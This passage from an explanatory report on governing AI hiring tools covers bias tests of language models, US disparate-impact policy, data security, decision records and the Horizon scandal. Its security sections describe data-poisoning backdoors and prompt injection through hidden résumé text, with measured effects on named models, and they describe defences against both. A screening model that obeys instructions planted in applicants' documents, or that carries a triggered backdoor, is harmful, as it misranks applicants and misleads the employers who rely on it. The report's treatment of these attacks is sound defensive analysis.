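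The privacy objection is that a list of applicants' ethnicities is dangerous to hold, whatever the reason for collecting it, because someone could steal it or the employer could use it to discriminate. The EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of Article 4a but warned of function creep, the gradual use of data for new purposes. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Kennedys, reports that they objected to the draft requiring processing to be "necessary" rather than "strictly necessary". They also wanted processing outside high-risk systems limited to cases where bias could do serious harm. The final text restores the stricter wording and goes some way towards the second request. Whether the safeguards work will depend mostly on whether organisations delete the data when they should.

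Two of the safeguards make outside checks harder. The employer may hold the ethnicity data while the vendor holds the model, and a literal reading of the fourth condition would stop the employer from sending the data to the vendor or to an auditor. Amsterdam's arrangement could avoid this, because the outsiders designed the tests while the city ran them and released only totals. Once the data is deleted, nobody can repeat the test, so the organisation should keep the totals, the test code and the model version.

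### Tests on language models that screen applicants

Paired tests, in which two applications differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or race, need no real applicants. Economists have sent pairs with typically white and typically Black names to human employers for decades. A recent experiment found that large US companies contacted applicants with typically white names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with typically Black names.

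Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated that design with 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They built 24,024 pairs of profiles for real entry-level vacancies and asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" to offering each candidate a phone interview. Only pairs with different answers affect the result. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, only the white-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. The difference is 510 pairs out of 24,024, or a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names.

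Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, although two of these results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. The researchers suspect that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then came closer to neutrality, but the researchers did not test this.

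An employer therefore can't assume that a language model is biased in the familiar direction, or that a result for one version holds for the next. Averages can also hide arbitrary treatment. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in about 15% of pairs (3,643), even though only the names differed. Even if those differences had cancelled out between the groups, many individuals would still have gained or lost an interview because of their names.

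The test was simpler than real hiring. The models saw only the firm, job title, location and date of each vacancy, and the researchers turned off the step-by-step reasoning of the newer OpenAI models. The test also used yes-or-no answers, which can miss small differences. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a study with a similar design, instead asks models how qualified each candidate is.

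The wording of the job advertisement may also affect how models score candidates. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download and run. Advertisements with "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as ambition and competitiveness, lowered the models' scores for women, and "communal" language, which stresses cooperation, partly reversed this. The effect was about 0.31 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the maximum). Language that subtly signals who does not belong had a larger effect on the scores of non-white candidates, between 0.65 and 0.76. When the models played job seekers, this language also made non-white personas less interested in applying.

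These results seem to contradict those of Gao and colleagues, but the studies used different models and methods. The effect in the second study came mainly from an explicit label stating the candidate's group. Few real résumés contain such a label, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. Employers still have a reason to test the tool with their own advertisements, because a vendor's test with neutral text would miss a bias that the employer's wording triggers.

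Paired tests can't replace a comparison of real outcomes. A tool that marks down everyone with a career gap will score two résumés the same if they differ only in the applicant's gender, but women may still advance much less often than men because they are more likely to have gaps.

### The US federal position on disparate impact

The four-fifths guideline may soon lose its official status. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978 to apply the doctrine of disparate impact. Under this doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The Supreme Court accepted the doctrine in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high school education or a passing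 score on an intelligence test when neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote the doctrine into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

A claim under the Act has three steps. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that is equally effective and has less disparate impact, but which the employer refuses to adopt.

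In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional. It mainly argues that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters had done better than others on a promotion exam. The department could keep the results and risk disparate-impact liability, or discard them because of the racial disparity and deny deserved promotions.

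The opinion makes the second step much easier for employers. A practice need only be "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and the Justice Department gives aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores as examples of what employers can use. Even an applicant's browser might pass this test, since using it added two good performers per 100 in the vendor's trial. Applicants must show from the start that the specific practice caused the gap. This is hard without the tool's inputs and settings, which the employer and vendor hold.

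Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Education Department rescinded its own disparate-impact rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw the 1978 guidelines to the White House for review.

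Outsiders may also have less data. The EEOC voted in July to propose ending the annual reports in which larger companies count their workers by sex, race and type of job (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). An employer could still test its own tool without these reports, since they don't cover rejected applicants.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that civil rights law applies the right test to any screening device by examining whether it measures what the job requires. The Justice Department's concern about race-based decisions is reasonable, but it is a weaker objection to testing than to some of the remedies. An employer that finds a gap and drops an unnecessary degree requirement helps every capable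 applicant without a degree, whatever their race.

The doctrine also remains law. The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that private and state-law claims can continue. New York City still requires bias audits of hiring tools. In the same month as the opinion, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large vendor of screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

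A US employer therefore still has good reason to test, but should be careful how it corrects a gap. The 1991 Act forbids different cut-off scores for different races or sexes. The Justice Department's opinion also treats a neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. An employer that removes the degree requirement should record that the job doesn't need a degree, and keep the evidence with the test results.

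## Keeping the information secure

Information that passed every check can still become wrong if someone later changes it. Security specialists protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and losing any of these can lead to a bad decision.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Suppose the vendor's files leak, and an applicant's current manager learns from them that she is looking for another job and passes her over for promotion. The leak has led to a bad decision about her at a different company, even though the hiring tool worked properly.

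Integrity means that only authorised people can alter the system's training data or inputs. If a recruiter raises a friend's test score from 55 to 85, the friend gets an interview and the applicant who was in 200th place is rejected.

Availability means the information is there when the system needs it. Suppose the public licence register is offline on the night the tool scores the applications, so the tool counts 40 licensed applicants as unlicensed and 12 of them drop out of the top 200. This failure is easy to miss because there was no attack and the ranked list looks complete.

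### What the law requires

*Article 32 Security of processing* in the General Data Protection Regulation already requires both the employer and a vendor that processes data for it to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. The measures it lists include encryption, replacing names with codes, being able to restore access to data promptly after an incident, and protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of processing systems.

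An organisation can break this rule even when criminals take the data. CNIL's *Data breach* (2026), a notice from the French data protection regulator, announces a €5 million fine for France Travail, the public employment service. In early 2024, hackers used deception to get into the accounts of advisers at partner organisations that help disabled people find work. Those accounts gave them access to data on everyone who had registered with France Travail in the previous 20 years. EDPB's *Data breach*, a summary from the EU's data protection board, adds that the data included national insurance numbers and home addresses, but that the hackers did not reach the complete files, which may contain health information.

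Article 15 of the AI Act will add duties for providers of high-risk systems from December 2027. It covers accidents as well as attacks. Under the European Commission's published text, systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. Holding the unchecked files until the licence register is available again would be a simple fail-safe plan.

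Systems must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The article names five problems that providers must address where appropriate:

- data poisoning, which is tampering with the training data
- model poisoning, which is tampering with ready-made components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality
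- flaws in the model itself

A résumé that contains instructions for the screening model probably counts as an input designed to make it err. The recruiter who changes her friend's score is harder to classify, because she works for the deployer and has permission to open the file. The data protection rule covers her conduct more clearly. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes between adversarial and non-adversarial causes, either of which can affect the model, its input data or its training data.

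Neither law specifies which controls to install. The most detailed official advice is NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies issued in May 2025. It is not binding on private employers. Later guidance from agencies in eight countries refers readers to it. Australia's cybersecurity agency first published this later guidance in October 2025 (ASD's ACSC, 2025), and New Zealand's edition is NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. It extends the advice from data to models, software, hardware and outside services. For example, a model file downloaded from a sharing site can contain malicious code that runs when someone opens the file.

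### Data poisoning

Data poisoning means planting false or malicious material in the data a system learns from or retrieves. Some attackers want to make the system worse in general. Others want to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or phrase, called a trigger. In a hiring tool, a backdoor might give a high score to anyone whose résumé mentions a certain club.

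Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training data, so the largest models, which train on the most data, would be the hardest to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The team added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

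The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Random checks would almost never find any of the 250 documents. If documents in that training set averaged 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the set would contain about 260 million documents. A random sample of 300 would then have roughly a 1 in 3,500 chance of including even one of the 250.

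A hiring vendor is more likely to adapt an existing model than to train one from scratch. The researchers also tested this case, adapting two models with data that taught them to answer harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which they increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000 for one of the models. A vendor that pools past applications from dozens of employers therefore can't assume that the honest employers' records will dilute the effect of a dishonest employer's.

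These results have limits. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers did not test anything as subtle as favouring certain applicants. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The largest model they trained was also much smaller than today's leading ones.

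Even so, the study undermines official advice from the NSA and its partners, who suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, if there are only a few, so that the model forgets them. In the experiments, a few hundred poisoned documents were enough to compromise the model however much clean text surrounded them. Extra clean data may help more if the model learns from it after the poisoned documents, as in the German experiment, but an organisation that doesn't know about the poisoning can't arrange that.

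It is hard to tell how common these attacks are outside laboratories. The later guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners states that attackers are already poisoning training data, but does not name any victims.

### Instructions hidden in a résumé

An attacker can manipulate a system without access to its training data if the system reads documents the attacker writes. For example, a language model that screens applicants receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's résumé as one stream of text. In an attack called prompt injection, the applicant includes a sentence addressed to the model, which the model may treat as an instruction from the employer. A recruiter may not see the sentence, because the text that software extracts from a file can differ from what appears on the page.

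Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They asked two models to rank ten invented candidates for an IT support job, with and without an added sentence in one résumé. The sentence either praised the candidate or told the model how to rank them, but added no qualifications. The table gives the results for ten equally experienced candidates.

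| Model | Added sentence | Rounds in which the candidate rose | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Praise | 86.2% | 4.2 places |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instruction | 85.4% | 4.1 places |
| GPT-4o-mini | Praise | 7.4% | 0.6 places |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instruction | 59.7% | 2.4 places |

The researchers then used five candidates with ten years' experience and five with only five years'. When one of the less experienced candidates added the instruction, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved that candidate up in 93.2% of rounds, by 6.5 places on average. Only four other candidates had five years' experience, so a rise of that size means overtaking at least two or three of the more experienced candidates. The researchers write that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones, which seems to understate this result.

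When candidates were equally experienced, the advantage shrank as more of them used the trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it was close to zero once about 80% did. The figures come from one job description and small pools, and a rise of just one place counts as a success. Neither model is current, so an employer should test its own tool.

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting software company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to influence screening in about 1% of them. In over 90% of these, the hidden text contained no instructions, only skills, experience or other job-related text that a recruiter would not see. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, presumably to get past keyword searches. In one of the two datasets, the share of résumés with hidden text was between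 0.6% and 0.8% until 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025.

The true share could be higher. The researchers manually checked 100 résumés that their software had cleared and found no hidden text, but a sample of that size can't rule out hidden text in up to 3% of cleared résumés. They also did not measure how often hidden text gets an applicant an interview.

### Five controls and their gaps

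Controls work best when applied in the order in which information reaches the system, starting with **provenance checks**. The vendor records where each dataset came from, prefers sources it knows, and keeps outside data on an isolated computer until someone has tested it. These checks matter most for material from the web, because some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace what it points to. According to the NSA guidance, gaining enough control to poison such a dataset can cost as little as $60. Provenance checks fail when a reputable source has been careless, for example, when an employer never noticed false records in its own files.

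The vendor can also sign and version its datasets. It computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file, and the person responsible signs the hash digitally. Each revision gets a new version number and the signature of whoever made it. If the signature does not match when training begins, the vendor stops and investigates. As NCSC-NZ and its partners point out, signing does not reveal changes made before the data was published. It also doesn't stop an authorised employee from signing a bad revision, though it identifies who signed it. The revision history needs protection too, which is one use of tamper-evident logs.

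**Least access** means that each person and program can reach only what the task requires. An adviser at a French partner organisation, for example, surely didn't need 20 years of records on every job seeker in the country. The vendor behind McHire, a hiring chatbot for McDonald's restaurants, also neglected this rule. SecurityWeek reports that two researchers got into a test account with the username and password "123456", and that weaknesses in the system exposed the personal information of over 64 million applicants. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners advise against giving AI agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data. A screening model should be able to read the application it is assessing, but not change another applicant's score or send emails. Least access does not stop people from misusing the access they need, or a thief from using their accounts,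 but it does limit the damage.

The fourth control separates instructions from case material. The software puts the résumé in a marked block and tells the model to treat everything inside as information to assess, never as instructions. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared this with filtering, which searches for suspicious text and removes it. On 104 synthetic documents, filtering alone left 16.7% of attacks effective, while separation alone stopped them all. But the screening model was a simulation programmed to obey only text outside the marked block, so separation was almost certain to get a perfect score. A real language model may still follow an instruction inside the block. I would use separation because it takes little effort to add, but I would not rely on it until the employer has tested it with the actual model.

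Separation also doesn't protect against false qualifications, which the model processes as ordinary information. The employer can find hidden ones by comparing the text that software extracts from a résumé with the text visible on the page. The faster of the two detectors that Zhang and colleagues built does roughly this for about $0.0001 per résumé, or ten cents for the employer's 1,000 applications. About 86% of its flags were correct. At the rate the researchers observed, it would flag about 13 of the 1,000 applicants, of whom perhaps two would have done nothing wrong, so a recruiter should look at each flagged file before rejecting anyone. Of the three general-purpose detectors the researchers tried, two found 7% or less of the hidden text, and over 99% of the third's flags were wrong. The employer can find false claims in visible text only by checking them with the university or the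 licence register.

The vendor or employer should test the system after every data change, including when staff feedback becomes new training data. The employer could keep 200 old applications with agreed outcomes, add some résumés that contain instructions to the model, and rescore them all each time. According to the NSA guidance, a sudden change in the scores is more likely to come from an attack, and a slow one from drift. A patient attacker could imitate drift, however. Keeping the previous version of the system lets the employer go back to it while someone investigates. The main gap in this testing is backdoors, because the poisoned models that Souly and colleagues adapted behaved normally without the trigger, and a test set without the trigger would show nothing wrong.

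### Secrecy and scrutiny

Showing outsiders how a system works can make it easier to attack, as vendors often argue, but the risk depends on the control. Barach's tests included attackers who had read the filter and reworded their text to get around it, so publishing a filter's exact patterns would weaken it. Disclosure is much less risky for signed datasets, because an attacker who knows about the signatures still can't forge one without the secret key. A vendor that withholds information for security reasons should therefore have to identify what it is withholding and explain what an attacker could do with it.

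The vendor may also have commercial reasons for secrecy, as the credit bureau SCHUFA did when it withheld its weights. Applicants' data, however, is kept secret to protect the applicants, so an employer can cite confidentiality to refuse an auditor a copy of everyone's files, but not to refuse a rejected applicant a copy of her own.

Partial disclosure often works. The poisoning researchers published their findings but withheld the code and data. They argued that attackers have to choose their poisoned examples first, and defenders who know about the danger can then inspect the data and the model.

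Audits of commercial systems usually protect confidential information through secure rooms, staged disclosure and confidentiality terms. In a secure room, the auditor examines the model and data on a computer that the vendor controls, and takes away only the results. The vendor could show a cleaned-up version, so the auditor should compare the hash of the version shown with that of the version that made the decisions. The auditor also needs to bring new test cases, since the vendor may have prepared for the old ones. The purpose of the audit determines how much of the system the auditor should see.

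Staged disclosure gives details of an unfixed weakness first to the vendor and the regulator, then to the employers that use the tool, and to the public once there is a fix. It needs a deadline, perhaps 90 days, or the vendor can delay publication by leaving the weakness unfixed. Applicants may have less than 90 days to bring a claim, but the employer can tell them promptly that a fault affected their scores without explaining how to exploit it.

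Confidentiality terms let the auditor see secrets in return for a promise not to reveal them. If the terms are too broad, a company can use them to hide a bad result, so they should let the auditor publish the conclusions and report suspected lawbreaking to a regulator. An employer can add these permissions to the audit terms in its vendor contract. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* lists other security terms that the agencies suggest, including continuity of service and limits on the vendor's use of customer data for training.

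## Recording how the system was built and what it decided

When a rejected applicant complains, the employer and its vendor need two kinds of record to answer her. The first describes how the vendor built and tested the hiring tool, and it changes only when the tool does. The second describes what the tool and the recruiters did with her application. Both records need the tool's version number, because without it nobody can tell which test results apply to her case.

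### How the vendor built the tool

In the late 2010s, AI researchers devised two standard formats for recording how a system was built. A datasheet describes why a dataset was collected, where it came from, what it leaves out, how it was labelled and cleaned, and which uses it suits. A model card describes a trained model's version and intended uses, how its makers tested it, and how accurate it is for different groups.

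The vendor's datasheet would show that only 300 of the applicants were over 55, and that 500 of its 10,000 past applications came from one employer's old database, so a buyer could ask whether anyone had checked those 500. Neither format has legal force in itself, and a vendor can fill in both with vague answers.

The EU AI Act makes much of this content compulsory for high-risk systems from December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires providers to write technical documentation before they sell a system, and to keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include:

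- the main design choices, the assumptions behind them, and what the system optimises for
- datasheets on the training data, covering its provenance, selection, labelling and cleaning
- any ready-made models from other companies, and how the provider changed them
- test methods, accuracy for particular groups, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- security measures, human oversight measures and later changes to the system

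The first item may be the most valuable. Such a rule would have required the maker of the US health algorithm to record that it optimised for next year's costs. A reader could then have asked why hospitals looking for the sickest patients would want an algorithm that did that.

The intended readers, however, are regulators and the bodies that assess conformity with the Act. The employer gets instructions for use, and the applicant gets neither document. The Act lets small companies provide the information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up. The July 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, the next size up.

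A vendor that builds its tool on another company's language model may be unable to complete the documentation. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with an Italian bank on a checklist for hiring systems, point out that the vendor remains responsible for compliance even if the model's maker keeps the necessary information secret. In that case the vendor should record what it asked for, when, and what answer it got, because otherwise a regulator can't tell whether a blank entry is an oversight.

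### What the tool did

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the sale, and to the deployer's monitoring during use, but the article does not list explaining a person's rejection as a purpose.

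The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must include the period of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. The provider of a hiring tool has to work out what level of traceability is appropriate. A log with times, scores and error messages might be enough, even without the résumé as the tool read it.

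The retention rules are more specific. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the rules for providers in *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* and *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and the European Commission publishes the rule for deployers.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service | 18 |
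| Logs under the provider's control | Provider | Six months | 19 |
| Logs under the deployer's control | Deployer | Six months | 26(6) |

Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires. For everyone else, the retention period must suit the system's purpose, so the EU minimum of six months may be too short. California's employment rules require four years. If an applicant learns after eight months that the tool misread scanned résumés, an employer that kept the logs for only six months would no longer have them to check.

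If the tool runs on the vendor's servers, the employer may have no logs "under their control". What the employer can obtain then depends on its contract.

### One applicant's decision record

A log is only one part of a decision record. The table shows what a full record might contain for one of the 800 applicants the fictional employer rejected.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Whether to invite applicant 417 to interview for vacancy 12 |
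| Input as received | Scanned résumé (file kept); work-sample test, 72 out of 100; licence, valid |
| Input as the tool read it | Similar work from March 2021 to August 2021 (5 months); test 72; licence valid |
| Sources and dates | Résumé from the applicant, 1 September 2026; test from the employer's test site, 3 September; licence from the public register, 7 September |
| Model version | 4.2, in use since 15 June |
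| Instructions and settings | Scoring instructions, version 9; weights, version 3; "degree required" off |
| Output | Score 61, rank 214 of 1,000 |
| Threshold | The top 200 go forward; the lowest score among them was 64 |
| Human action | Recruiter R. Lind approved the list of 200 and did not open this file |
| Reason given | "Less similar work experience than the applicants we invited" |
| Times | Scored 7 September, 02:14; list approved 8 September, 09:41; email sent 10:00 |
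| Limits | Applies to vacancy 12 only; not a finding that the applicant is unqualified |
| Challenge | Write to the head of personnel, who can order a new assessment |

The employer can test the record by asking someone who has never worked with the tool to reconstruct the decision using only the record and the files it refers to.

She opens the scanned résumé and finds that the job ended in August 2026, so the applicant has more than five years of similar work, not five months. Running version 4.2 on the data as the tool read them reproduces the recorded score of 61. With the correct date, the score is 70, which is above 64. She has found the error and where it occurred, and the employer now knows to check the other scanned résumés. With only the time, model version and score, she would have seen nothing wrong.

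The rerun is harder if the tool uses a language model, because its answers can vary between runs. She might run it 20 times and see whether 61 falls within the usual range. If the vendor's supplier has withdrawn the model, she can't run it at all, and the record should include this fact.

Ordinary logs are more likely to lack the line on human action than any other. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors miss many important failures, because those failures come from confusion about who was supposed to do what and whether anyone exercised oversight. As proof of oversight, IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* asks for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened. It rejects the organisational chart that organisations often produce instead.

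### Reviewability and record sufficiency

The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe and the computer scientists Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh proposed a broader standard called reviewability. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, summarises it as a method for deciding what to record at each stage of an automated decision process: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. The information should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever reviews it. For the hiring tool, commissioning records would show why the employer bought it and who decided to interview 200 people, which Applicant 417's record cannot show.

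Reviewability leaves the format of the records open. Brandes proposes one for single decisions where the answer was not obvious. In his definition, a record is sufficient if it is true and if a reader who has only the record and the items it cites can do four things:

- explain the decision
- tell how far anyone may rely on it
- work it out again, or see why that is impossible
- challenge it

He derives ten questions from these uses. Most correspond to lines in the table, but two are easy to forget: what the decision does not establish, and what must stay true for it to remain valid. The first is the reason for the "Limits" line. If next year's tool finds "rejected" in applicant 417's file, it may treat this as evidence that she is unsuitable, when it means only that she ranked 214th for one vacancy.

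The timing of a record also matters, because a reader cannot tell an accurate record written months later from an excuse. This is partly why US courts judge a federal agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. Brandes's software flags any record made more than 24 hours after the decision.

Software can detect only some of the faults in a record. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented records, each with a single defect, and ran them through a standard format check. The check caught every version that lacked a required section and none of the others. It also passed a record whose claim, rule, scope, limits and route of challenge were all empty. His additional checks can find empty fields, but not vague or false answers. Spotting vague answers takes a human reader, and identifying false ones requires evidence from outside the record.

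Real records can also be uninformative. Brandes examined 25 notices in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the content or account fell under the rule. The sample is small, and a language model coded the notices, though Brandes checked the coding. But "less similar work experience" would be just as uninformative if the employer sent it to all 800 rejected applicants, even though it roughly describes what happened here. Whether a model's own account of its reasons is true is a separate question.

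### When several agents share a decision

Some systems divide a decision among several AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and uses other software to carry them out. Suppose one agent reads the résumé, a second checks the licence register, a third scores the applicant, and a fourth coordinates them. If the register is offline, the second agent might report "no licence found", and the third might then score the applicant as unlicensed. Each agent's log would look normal. A reviewer could find the error only if the record included both the register's response and the message the second agent passed to the third.

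Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe deploying agents that check the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. US law requires lenders to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. To meet that duty, the team had to record evidence where one agent passed material to another, because logs of individual model calls did not show which document had led to which part of the outcome.

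The system already logged every tool call, and the logs were good enough for fixing bugs, but nobody could connect them to a particular applicant. The team then required each call to carry the applicant's case number, which let internal auditors reconstruct the whole chain of calls from that number alone. The change took a lot of work because the team had to alter and retest every existing tool, so it makes sense to include a case number from the start.

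Internal auditors also found a fault that the system's monitoring had missed. The compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the new policy was still waiting for sign-off, and the agents went on applying the old one. A case record should therefore include the policy version and the dates it took effect and expired, so that a reviewer can see whether it was out of date.

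Guda and colleagues prove that an automatic check can establish from the case number whether the record meets five conditions, such as an approved policy and permitted tools. The proof assumes that every tool and model call passes through the logged route. If a script calls a tool directly, the call isn't logged, and the check can pass an incomplete record. Even a complete record can describe a wrong decision. The practical evidence comes from one deployment with confidential records, so outsiders can't confirm it.

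Practice in this area is still unsettled. In an international statement on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing agents, but describe multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research. However many agents a system has, no agent should control its own log, because an auditor cannot confirm that a record is complete if only the audited party writes it.

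### Showing that nobody changed the record

A complete record is of little use if someone can edit it unnoticed after a complaint. Chaining hashes, the short codes that also protect the vendor's datasets, makes such edits detectable. Each entry's hash depends on its content and on the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry changes the hashes that follow.

A toy version, simple enough to work out by hand, multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry has no previous code, so its code is its own number. Suppose applicant 417 complains, and someone then changes her score from 61 to 51 to make the rejection look less close.

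| Entry | Number | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score | 61, later changed to 51 | 61 | 51 |
| 2. Lowest score invited | 64 | 7 × 61 + 64 = 491, so 91 | 7 × 51 + 64 = 421, so 21 |
| 3. Seconds the recruiter spent on the file | 0 | 7 × 91 + 0 = 637, so 37 | 7 × 21 + 0 = 147, so 47 |

The change to the first entry alters every later code. Anyone who wrote down the original final code, 37, can tell that the log has changed. Because these codes have only two digits, a cheat could easily find other entries that also produce a final code of 37. Real hash functions produce codes so long that finding a match is practically impossible.

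But whoever controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate all the later codes. The employer should therefore send the latest code every night to an outsider, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. The outsider learns nothing about the applicants from the code. Changes made before the nightly deposit, entries that were false from the start, and events that nobody recorded can still escape detection. Numbering the entries helps reveal deletions.

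The AI Act requires logs but not tamper evidence. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) describes the Act's logs as tamper-resistant, but Article 12 does not require this. An employer that wants a hash chain has to ask its vendor for one.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999, the UK Post Office began introducing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. The software sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. The UK government acknowledges that hundreds of subpostmasters were wrongfully convicted.

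Fujitsu's support staff kept a log of known errors in Horizon, and some could alter branch accounts remotely. In 2021 the Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had known of serious issues with Horizon's reliability and had failed to disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The courts hearing those cases saw branch accounts that the Post Office presented as reliable, but not the records that would have cast doubt on them. A hash chain could have exposed some later changes to the accounts, but not a bug that wrote the wrong figure in the first place, so defendants also needed the error log.

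Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act used to require anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly and that any faults had not affected the output, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (11 February 2026). Since Parliament repealed the section in 1999, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. An opinion article in Computer Weekly points out that a defendant is unlikely to have such evidence without access to the system.

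Reform has been slow. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on the presumption for 12 weeks from 21 January 2025. That August, another concealed fault came to light, this time in the courts' own software, which had caused evidence to be lost, overwritten or apparently lost (Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*). In February 2026 peers debated an amendment that would restore section 69. A briefing from the law reform charity JUSTICE, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), presents the amendment as a safeguard against another Horizon.

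By 10 March, peers expected the government to change court procedure rules but leave the presumption in place, according to Parallel Parliament. Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how anyone could contest a computer error without proper access to the system. Lord Beamish thought the government had put the 2025 consultation in the "too hard to deal with" category. He also described the first appeal over Capture, an earlier Post Office program. The Post Office was opposing the appeal, although it had told campaigners that it had no information about Capture.

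Restoring section 69 would take up a lot of court time, because almost all evidence now passes through a computer and someone would have to prove that every phone and email server worked properly. A narrower duty to disclose known errors, changes and access records when someone disputes the output would address much of what went wrong with Horizon. An employer can adopt the same rule for its hiring tool without waiting for Parliament.

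### Deleting personal data and limiting the cost

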